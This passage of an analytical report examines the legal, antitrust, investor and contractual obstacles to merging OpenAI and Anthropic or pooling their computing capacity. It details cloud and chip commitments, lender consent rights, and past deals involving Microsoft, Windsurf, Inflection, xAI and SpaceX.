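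None of these decisions approved a partnership on its merits. The CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic was too small in the UK for the merger rules to apply. The Google decision is more useful because the CMA considered whether a large supplier with nonvoting shares could steer Anthropic, and concluded that Google could not.

The Microsoft case took almost 15 months from the CMA's first public request for comments, even though the CMA never began a full merger investigation. OpenAI became less reliant on Microsoft's computing power during that time, which helped the CMA conclude that Microsoft did not control it. A merger between two leading labs would clearly count as a merger, so regulators could begin with its effects on competition.

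### What the Google search case required

Google came close to having to sell its Anthropic stake. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The US Justice Department then proposed remedies that would have made Google give up its investments in AI companies that might compete with search. Anthropic objected because it feared a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money.

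The department dropped the demand in March 2025. It said that banning such investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked for advance notice of new ones instead. Mehta's decision on remedies in September 2025 left Google's existing stake in place. His main restriction on AI barred Google from making exclusive deals to put its Gemini chatbot app on phones and other devices.

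The case suggests that antitrust law may not separate the labs from their investors before a merger. Even after a court found Google to be an illegal monopolist, the government decided that a forced sale might do more harm than good. Google has since invested about $20 billion more in Anthropic.

### Which findings are out of date

The findings on exclusivity are the most out of date. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights at OpenAI in April 2026, and Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. A supplier that threatened to leave would still cause serious problems, but neither lab still relies on a single supplier for chips.

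Spending commitments have grown so much that they no longer work as the FTC staff described. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, about six times as much. Anthropic will have to get most of that $110 billion from customers, other investors or lenders, so the commitment now ties it to Amazon much more than the original investment did.

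The reason for the UK's 2024 Amazon decision no longer applies either. Parliament has since raised the CMA's sales threshold from £70 million to £100 million, but Anthropic had revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would exceed the new threshold if UK customers provided even half a percent of that. The CMA would still need a new event to review, such as Amazon converting its remaining notes, and would have to find that the event gave Amazon material influence.

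The CMA could also see Google's case differently today, because it can consider commercial dependence as well as votes. Anthropic has agreed to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's own AI chips from 2028, on top of its cloud commitment, according to Infobae. Anthropic's other suppliers reduce that dependence, so the added purchases alone do not prove that Google can direct Anthropic's decisions.

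The FTC staff's concern about sensitive information has become more serious. In early 2025, each cloud company in the study had invested in only one of the two labs. Amazon and Microsoft now invest in and supply both, so each may learn the chip needs and product plans of two competing labs. Contracts can require separate teams and limit what employees share, but the labs have to trust their suppliers to follow those rules.

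### Investors with money on both sides

The main investors in the two labs overlap as follows.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | Competing interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% in September 2026 | Committed $5 billion in late 2025, plus part of the private sale | Sells cloud services and builds its own models |
| Amazon | Bought $15 billion of preferred shares and committed to $35 billion more | 14.6%, plus notes | Sells cloud services and builds its own models |
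| Nvidia | Committed $30 billion | Committed $10 billion in late 2025 and bought $10 billion more in November 2026 | Sells chips to both |
| Google | No known stake | About 13.4% | Owns Google DeepMind and sells cloud services |

In 2015, Google also invested in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A merger of any two of these labs would therefore involve at least one large technology company that already has an interest in the outcome.

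Shared investors could make a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic easier. An investor with equal stakes in both labs would not care which one got the better price, and it would gain if the merged company saved money by not training two similar models. Microsoft's 24% stake in OpenAI could help win shareholder approval there. At Anthropic, the investors' support would help mainly by reassuring the founders and removing the threat of contract disputes or appraisal claims.

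Compute pooling could benefit more. Amazon rents capacity to both labs, so it could let both use some of its chips for a joint project. It already knows what hardware each lab runs on, and it would have a financial interest in both labs' success. Microsoft is in a similar position. A project that started with either company would need to persuade fewer parties than one that combined capacity from many suppliers.

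But none of the large investors is neutral on price. Suppose a change in the merger terms moved $100 billion of value from Anthropic's shareholders to OpenAI's. Amazon would lose about $14.6 billion on its Anthropic shares, and more on its notes. Its first $15 billion of OpenAI stock is probably about 1.8% of that company, so it would get back less than $2 billion. Microsoft would gain about $24 billion on its OpenAI stake and lose much less on Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft would therefore want opposite changes to the merger terms, even though both own shares in both labs.

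Nvidia's stakes are more balanced, but it also sells chips. If the merged lab trained one large model instead of two, it might buy fewer chips or use its size to demand lower prices. Google would have the most obvious conflict of interest, because it would own part of Google DeepMind's most direct competitor and might gain more from delaying that competitor than from helping it.

A merger would also give regulators more to object to, because three of the largest cloud companies would together own more than a quarter of a company that bought their services and competed with their models. At valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.4 trillion for Anthropic, a share exchange would give Microsoft about 11% of the merged company, Amazon between 8% and 9%, and Google about 7%, before counting options and Amazon's remaining notes.

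Nonvoting shares reduce this problem but do not remove it. Such investments have historically stayed outside formal merger review but still attracted antitrust attention, according to Newsquawk. US rules on advance notice of share purchases generally cover only shares that can elect directors. However, the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, can apply to any purchase of shares, voting or nonvoting, that may substantially lessen competition.

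The US agencies have also supported broader claims against investors with stakes in competing firms. Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had used minority stakes in coal companies to reduce production. The FTC and the Justice Department backed the states' legal theory in 2025. The agencies would have a stronger case against a cloud company that encouraged two labs to merge or slow their research than against one that held its shares passively.

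Regulators could delay a merger for a long time by ordering the cloud companies to sell their stakes first. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares were together worth more than $300 billion at the offering price, almost four times the value of the shares in Anthropic's public offering. Selling them quickly could depress the price and leave fewer buyers for any new shares the merged lab needed to issue. Regulators could instead set milder conditions, such as requiring the cloud companies' shares to be nonvoting and barring the companies from seeing rivals' plans. The companies could meet those conditions without selling any shares, but Microsoft would have to give up the votes it now has at OpenAI.

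## Cloud and chip contracts: who owns the computing power a pool would need

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computers they use to train and run their models. An order requiring either lab to hand over its computing power would cover the lab's rights under its rental contracts. The machines would still belong to other companies, many of which bought them with borrowed money. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX own much more of the computers they use, so an order to one of them would cover the chips themselves.

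### The layers of one data centre

OpenAI trains models on a large campus in Abilene, Texas, but is not the site's tenant. Lancium, an energy company, developed the site and its power supply. Crusoe built the data centre and, according to a Financial Times report from May 2025, owned it jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl. JPMorgan Chase had provided most of the debt, through two loans totalling $9.6 billion. Oracle had agreed to lease the site for 15 years and planned to buy about $40 billion of Nvidia's chips for it and rent their computing power to OpenAI.

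If OpenAI gave up its place at Abilene to a joint project, Oracle would still own the chips and owe rent to the building's owners, Crusoe and Blue Owl, who would still owe the bank. Oracle relies on OpenAI's payments to cover its costs, and the owners rely on Oracle's rent to repay their loans, so all of them would want to know whether the new user could pay.

Anthropic's arrangements vary. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic, so that deal involves few parties. Under a newer strategy called Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the land, electricity and daily operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

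Much of the leased equipment will be tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal from October 2026 in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company. That company will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. A government that wanted those chips would have to deal with the new company and its lenders as well as Anthropic.

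### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the contracts in Anthropic's October 26 prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a week later Anthropic raised the figure for Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The table uses the later figure.

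| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
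| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after an unfixed serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After an unfixed serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or a breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After missed delivery or a breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda lacks a building in time |
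| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed sum | From 2027 | Only after an unfixed serious breach by AMD |
| Google and other TPU providers | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivered 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay commitments. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a similar clause in the Amazon contract.

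The totals in press reports differ mostly because they count different contracts.

The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion covered cloud agreements in an earlier draft. The amounts it gave for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add up to about $338 billion. SpaceX's contracts, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and AMD's $20 billion bring the total to about $443 billion, so the Journal probably left out Broadcom's leases.

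In the story CNA carried, Reuters reported a total of $518 billion for six partners, including Broadcom but not Nscale or Lambda. Reuters also said about 80% was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom.

Tom's Hardware got its total of roughly $800 billion by adding up every deal named in the October filing, including the TPUs that Anthropic expects to get from 2028. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that MarketWatch's similar estimate of $807 billion mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

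Anthropic puts its total compute commitments at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This updates the $895.4 billion in the previous amendment, which excluded the future TPUs and the AMD deal because neither had a fixed price, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains. If the update also excluded them, adding both would bring the total to at least $1.05 trillion.

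The first seven contracts in the table add up to about $644 billion, so about $257 billion of Anthropic's total comes from other commitments. Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, long after most of the named contracts end. Building leases probably account for much of the difference.

A joint project that was formed in early 2027 and took over existing computing contracts would at first get only a small part of the capacity, because most of it is still on order and suppliers have yet to build it. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

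The SpaceX capacity would be the easiest to redirect. The first contract, at $1.25 billion a month, covers a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Augment. Later agreements raised the bill to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, so SpaceX could take back all the chips by about the end of June 2027 and offer them to a joint project without a federal order.

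### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the best evidence about its computing contracts comes from its suppliers. But large suppliers often report even huge contracts only as part of a total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, found that Google and Amazon report their Anthropic contracts this way. OpenAI's contracts are similarly hard to identify in Oracle's filings. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year without naming the customer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

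| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years | Press report, 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Companies' announcement, October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, plus $100 billion over eight | Companies' announcements, November 2025 and February 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Supplier's announcement, September 2025 |
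| Cerebras | More than $10 billion | Companies' announcement, January 2026 |
| Google | Not public | |

These amounts total about $720 billion. OpenAI has already spent some of the money and may have signed larger contracts since, so this total is rough. The $500 billion Stargate programme overlaps with the Oracle contract, and OpenAI expects to share the programme's cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

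CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, has the smallest contract of the four largest suppliers but has published the most about it. CoreWeave (2025) announced deals of up to $11.9 billion in March, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September.

### What a cloud contract allows

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025, is public because CoreWeave filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave removed some passages, including at least one about assignment, but the remaining text is enough to compare how the agreement treats a merger with how it treats compute pooling.

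| Subject | Wording | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "solely for the business operations of Customer and its Affiliates" | OpenAI can't simply lend the machines to an outside project |
| Sublicensing | OpenAI may not "lease, resell or otherwise distribute any part of the Services" | CoreWeave has to agree before a third party gets access |
| Assignment | Consent is "not to be unreasonably withheld" | A transfer of the whole contract needs no consent if it goes to an affiliate or is part of a merger or a sale of substantially all assets |
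| Change of control | "Customer’s consent to any change of Control shall not be unreasonably withheld" | OpenAI appears to have a say in a takeover of CoreWeave |
| Termination | Either side can leave after an unfixed "material breach" or the other's insolvency | The visible text lets neither side leave just because it wants to |

OpenAI could more easily take this contract into a merger than share the machines with an independent project. A merged company could keep the whole contract without asking CoreWeave, unless a hidden passage says otherwise, but a project that wanted half the machines would need CoreWeave's agreement.

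The labs could try to avoid this by setting up a joint company. The contract counts a company as an affiliate only if one party controls more than 50% of its votes. If OpenAI and Anthropic each owned half, the joint company would not be an affiliate of either. If OpenAI owned 51%, the joint company could use OpenAI's machines, but under the same wording it could not use Anthropic's.

OpenAI might do better to keep the machines and sell a service to the project. The contract lets OpenAI use them to serve its own customers, so OpenAI could run the project's training jobs and charge for them. CoreWeave could object if the arrangement looked like resale. Its objection would be stronger if the project's staff controlled the machines and OpenAI only passed on the charges.

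The contract also treats a government order to the cloud company differently from one to the lab. CoreWeave may suspend service to comply with a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. The clause on events outside a party's control also covers "government actions or restrictions". OpenAI would not have to pay for service it did not get, and after 30 days it could cancel the affected order for service and recover unused prepayments. If the government told OpenAI to stop using the machines, OpenAI would probably still have to pay, because the clause on outside events does not excuse payment.

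Other customers may have negotiated different terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, for example, treats Meta's affiliates as part of the customer from the outset. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, like OpenAI's, let the customer leave only after a serious breach. The published accounts of Anthropic's contracts do not quote the rules on assignment or resale.

### What the lenders can stop

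CoreWeave borrowed against an earlier OpenAI agreement from March 2025. It transferred that agreement to a subsidiary, which is one of the borrowers. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) bars the borrowers from changing a major contract in a way that is material and harmful to the lenders. As long as the lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, still hold enough of the loan, other material changes need their consent, which they can't unreasonably refuse.

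The lenders also require the amounts billed and received over each three-month period to be at least 85% of the forecast. If the forecast is $300 million, the borrowers need $255 million. An order that moved a fifth of the work to a project that didn't pay would leave them with $240 million. CoreWeave could cover the $15 million shortfall with its own money, but since October 2026 it can do this in no more than three months out of any four. Beyond that limit, the lenders could declare a default.

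The amendment has no change-of-control clause. Loans like this often treat the parent's sale of the borrowing subsidiary as a default, but such a term would protect the banks if CoreWeave's business were sold, not if OpenAI merged.

A merger could matter more to Anthropic's creditors. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Investors can usually sell bonds with such ratings back to the company at 101% of face value if someone takes it over. Buying back $10 billion of bonds on those terms would cost $10.1 billion. The published accounts do not show whether Anthropic's bonds have such a clause, so a merger partner would have to check.

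The TPU leases could be a bigger problem. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that some payment or performance defaults could make much of the rent due immediately. Broadcom has agreed to help Anthropic pay the rent by buying $42 billion of convertible notes, and these defaults could also restrict Anthropic's use of the notes. If the owner of the chips treated an unauthorised transfer as a default, Anthropic could owe years of rent at once.

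Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the October financing. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would still be $11 billion short. Broadcom and the lenders would therefore have reason to oppose a transfer to a weaker tenant, or to ask the government to guarantee the rent.

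### Why the chips are not interchangeable

Engineers can convert a model's weights for use on almost any large AI chip, but the software around them is harder to move. Training code divides a model among thousands of chips, and the best way to divide it depends on each chip's memory and how the chips are connected. Engineers also write the most heavily used routines for one type of chip. Code for Nvidia chips often uses Nvidia's CUDA system, while Google and Amazon have their own compilers for TPUs and Trainium. A CUDA routine will not run on a TPU, and a translated version may give the right answers but run much slower than the chip allows.

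AI coding tools can shorten this work, but engineers still have to test the result, because small differences in arithmetic can disrupt a long training run. Mixing chip types within one run is also difficult because the chips normally have to exchange results after every step, so the fastest wait for the slowest. Even identical chips may be of limited use together if they are in distant data centres with slow connections.

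Anthropic is in a better position than most labs because its software spreads work across TPUs, Trainium and chips from Nvidia and AMD. But Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud* reports that Anthropic gives each platform specialised work, such as training, research or inference (running a finished model). So although Anthropic can move jobs between platforms, it can't run every job equally well on all of them.

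Excluding AMD and the future TPUs, TPUs make up about 44% of the value of Anthropic's named contracts, Nvidia chips 39%, and Amazon's cloud, which includes Trainium, 17%. Google DeepMind already trains on TPUs, so it could use that capacity quickly. OpenAI has much more experience with Nvidia chips, so it would probably start with those. Lenders see this difference too, and Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer users can take them.

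### Half of Anthropic's capacity goes to a joint project

Suppose that in March 2027 Anthropic agrees to give half of its rented capacity to a joint project that several labs own equally. Suppose also that Anthropic's supplier contracts have the same rules on use and resale as CoreWeave's, and that no federal order overrides them.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda would each have to consent before the project could use their machines directly. The owners of the leased TPUs would probably have to consent too, and might first need their lenders' approval. SpaceX could consent, or wait until it could cancel its existing contract and then sign its own with the project. The landowners would probably have no say unless their leases restricted who could use the buildings. One refusal could deprive the project of chips its software needed, though it would not stop the whole project.

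Anthropic would remain responsible for the bills unless each supplier released it. Half of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about $35 billion. If the project reimbursed Anthropic and left the contracts unchanged, the project's use would probably count towards Anthropic's minimum spending. If the project signed new contracts with the suppliers instead, they might charge it for the machines and still charge Anthropic for not using them. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum at Amazon, for example, averages $11 billion a year. If Anthropic bought only half that each year, it would eventually owe Amazon the other $55 billion. It could delay or reduce that bill by buying more in later years, depending on when Amazon measures the shortfall.

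Customers would not necessarily lose service. Tom's Hardware estimates how Anthropic divided its computing costs in the first half of 2026, and the table applies those shares to 100 units of capacity.

| Use | Before | If Anthropic cuts everything equally | If it cuts research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 27 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Free users | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Training, research and internal use | 66 | 33 | 16 |
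| Joint project | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Anthropic would have a strong reason to keep serving paying customers. In those six months it took in $16.3 billion and spent about $2.4 billion on computing to serve them, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar spent. It would probably cut research first, especially if the joint project was going to do that research anyway. But its own research capacity would then fall by three-quarters, so it would depend on the project for its next model.

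The capacity isn't all interchangeable, though the table treats it that way. If the project took mostly Nvidia chips, Anthropic would have to move any customers on them to TPUs or Trainium. It could make room by limiting free users and cheaper subscriptions. Businesses that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft account for almost half of Anthropic's revenue and would be harder to move, since many have to keep their data with a particular cloud provider. Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve, so even a short delay in moving customers could slow service or cause requests to be rejected.

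Anthropic could rent replacements, but they would be expensive. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts, and made an operating loss. Lost revenue could also raise its borrowing costs. The interest rate on the Broadcom notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion, the increase would cost it almost $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

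## Mergers and takeovers that were tried

The charters and contracts of the US labs let many people refuse a merger, and past attempts are the best evidence of who does refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger in 2023 and dropped the idea within days. In 2025 OpenAI rejected a bid from Elon Musk and then failed in its own attempt to buy a company. Musk's AI company, xAI, completed two mergers, both with companies he already controlled.

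### OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. By the end of that weekend, the remaining directors had talked to Anthropic about a merger. The fullest account comes from Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of those directors. He testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". Sutskever said another director, Helen Toner, told the board about it on a call. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the proposal. Sutskever remembered the talks as extremely brief and said they ended because Anthropic raised "some practical obstacles", but he did not know what those were.

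Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* suggests that the obstacles to merging OpenAI and Anthropic were their agreements with investors. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Microsoft then had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and Amazon and Google had agreed to invest in Anthropic that autumn. But Anthropic's leaders may just as well have worried about taking over a company whose staff were in revolt.

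Sutskever and Toner disagree about how the board viewed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive of all. In a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed that the others supported a merger. In testimony played at the trial in May 2026, she called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, 2026). The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Sutskever could easily have taken a willingness to consider the merger for support. He told the same court that he was "not excited" about it (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged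 Altman dishonesty*, 2026).

The directors probably could not have completed a merger even if they had all wanted one. Altman returned five days after he was fired, following protests by employees, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Microsoft had meanwhile proposed to hire Altman, Greg Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", as Field and Lopatto report. Anthropic might have ended up with OpenAI's name and model weights while most of the people who had built the models worked for Microsoft, which also had a licence to use the models.

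### Musk's offers for OpenAI

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had pushed years earlier for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, his car company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so he had a reason to portray Musk as seeking control. Musk told the court that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission. He had left the board in 2018 with neither.

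On February 10, 2025, a consortium led by xAI offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI's board rejected the offer four days later. Its chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the offer surprised him. He said for-profit investors buying a nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of" the organisation, according to DW.

Musk could not bypass the board by making an offer to shareholders, because a nonprofit has none. The board's refusal was therefore enough to end his bid, leaving him with the lawsuit he had already filed. A bidder today would be in much the same position because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group.

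The offer may still have affected the price of OpenAI's restructuring. Musk offered more than three times the reported value of the stake that the nonprofit was then due to receive. His offer was for control as well as a share of the profits, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the state attorneys general could ask about the higher one. A government that tried to buy out the Foundation cheaply could face similar questions about its price if a private bidder publicly offered more.

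### OpenAI and Windsurf

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a big announcement for the next day, but that none came. By July 11 the deal had collapsed and Google had hired Mohan. *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that OpenAI's exclusivity period had expired.

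Press reports differ on how firm OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf was. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) refers to an agreement, while Analytics India Magazine describes exclusive talks. Exclusive talks fit the outcome better, because a promise to negotiate with only one buyer expires, whereas a company that has signed a merger agreement usually can't accept another offer just because two months have passed.

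The reported obstacle was Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. According to Analytics India Magazine, Microsoft had rights to any intellectual property OpenAI acquired, and OpenAI did not want to give it Windsurf's. Microsoft sells a competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes Microsoft's access as only part of the reason the deal failed. These press accounts of a private contract are weaker evidence than the sworn testimony about 2023, but they at least identify an obstacle.

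If the accounts are right, Microsoft's existing rights were enough to stop the purchase without a vote or a veto. Those rights made Windsurf less valuable to OpenAI, and OpenAI could not fix this without Microsoft's agreement. The case also suggests that "OpenAI IP", the undefined term in Microsoft's current licence, could cover technology that OpenAI buys. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contract twice since then and may have narrowed the term's scope.

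### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

Google got much of what OpenAI had wanted without buying Windsurf. According to Bloomberg, it paid about $2.4 billion, took no stake, and hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff for Google DeepMind. The payment was about 80% of OpenAI's reported price. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* cites a report in The Information that the money covered several years of pay for the new employees and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Windsurf kept its owners and customers and appointed an interim chief executive. Three days later Cognition, another coding start-up, agreed to buy what was left of the company.

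Microsoft had made a similar deal in March 2024 with Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models. Microsoft hired two of the co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models.

These deals avoid most of the consents that a merger needs. No shares change hands, so stockholders have no merger to vote on and there is usually no change of control. A non-exclusive licence leaves the start-up with its technology, so investors who can veto asset sales and exclusive licences may not be able to block the deal. Each employee who moves accepts a new job with the buyer. Investors could still sue if the founders left with most of the company's value, so the buyer usually pays a licence fee large enough for the start-up to compensate its investors.

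Regulators may treat a deal made up of a licence and some hiring as a merger. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal, about five and a half months after Microsoft announced it.

A joint project could hire a frontier lab's staff and license its technology, as in the Windsurf deal, but it would get less of what it needed. Windsurf's value was largely in a few engineers and one product. OpenAI and Anthropic each have thousands of employees, and each lab's computing contracts would stay with the lab. A project that hired 300 Anthropic researchers and licensed the company's models would still have to find chips, and Anthropic's board would have to agree to the licence.

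### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI bought X, the social media company, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of its prospectus, describes both as transactions "between entities under common control", because Musk controlled all three companies.

In the second merger, SpaceX acquired xAI, which put a frontier lab inside a company worth $1.25 trillion. The deal closed about a week after the first press reports. Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) describes its structure, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal. SpaceX used a triangular merger, in which the buyer merges the target with a subsidiary set up for the purpose. xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary and kept its contracts and debts, and its shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share.

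xAI's lenders could have been a serious obstacle to its merger with SpaceX. xAI had taken on $12 billion of debt with X and had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. But the change-of-control clauses in its debt contracts made an exception for a "permitted holder", which included Musk and his affiliates. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at CreditSights, told Reuters that SpaceX presumably counted as one. The lenders also had little reason to object, because SpaceX was financially stronger than xAI. Some of xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar to 113.5 around the time of the merger.

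The legal separation was incomplete. SpaceX's prospectus lists three leases under which an xAI subsidiary will pay about $20.2 billion for computing equipment, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor Equity Partners, one of xAI's most important suppliers, owns the equipment, and its founder, Antonio Gracias, is on SpaceX's board.

Musk's control also simplified the votes. A private company can usually replace a shareholders' meeting with written consent from the holders of enough shares, so it does not have to wait out a notice period. OpenAI might save a few weeks this way while it remains private. Federal rules generally exempt mergers between companies with the same controlling owner from the antitrust waiting period, which may also have helped SpaceX.

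Minority shareholders in such a deal can still complain that one person set the price for both sides. In this case, some were glad to be bought out. xAI was spending about $1 billion a month, and one of its investors told the Financial Times that Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone", according to Semafor. Google also merged two labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Alphabet already owned both, so it did not need to buy anyone out.

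SpaceX's next large AI deal was with a company that Musk did not control. In April 2026 it announced that it could either buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). On June 16 it agreed to buy the company, and The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026) reports that the deal was another triangular merger. SpaceX expected the deal to close in the third quarter, pending regulatory approvals, according to Quartz (2026).

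SpaceX was the buyer in both deals and paid in its own shares, so the difference in speed probably comes largely from Musk's control of xAI. The April agreement also let SpaceX and Cursor start working together before they had approval to merge. Two frontier labs could do the same, though antitrust law would limit how much they could coordinate before closing.

Musk would have a harder time merging SpaceX with Tesla, an idea that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has promoted. Musk owned only about 20% of Tesla in November 2025, so the other shareholders could vote the merger down.

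Musk's control of SpaceX makes it hard for anyone else to merge with xAI. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and have a separate vote on certain mergers. In May 2026 Musk held 93.6% of them, counting his options. A Class B share generally becomes an ordinary share with one vote when it is transferred, even if the transfer is involuntary. If the government seized all of Musk's shares, it would get a little over a third of the total vote, based on the share counts in the June prospectus, and the few remaining Class B holders would elect a majority of the board. The government therefore could not take control of xAI as easily as Porcaro thinks it could take control of Anthropic.

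### Obstacles and delays compared

| Attempt | Main evidence | What stopped or allowed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Sworn testimony | Unspecified "practical obstacles"; a staff revolt soon brought Altman back | A few days, then dropped |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Press reports and a UK decision | Microsoft hired staff and took a licence instead of buying shares | UK clearance about 5½ months after the announcement |
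| Musk's consortium and OpenAI, 2025 | Sworn testimony | The nonprofit's board refused | Four days, then rejected |
| xAI and X, 2025 | Securities filing | Musk controlled both | Closed March 28, 2025; length of talks unknown |
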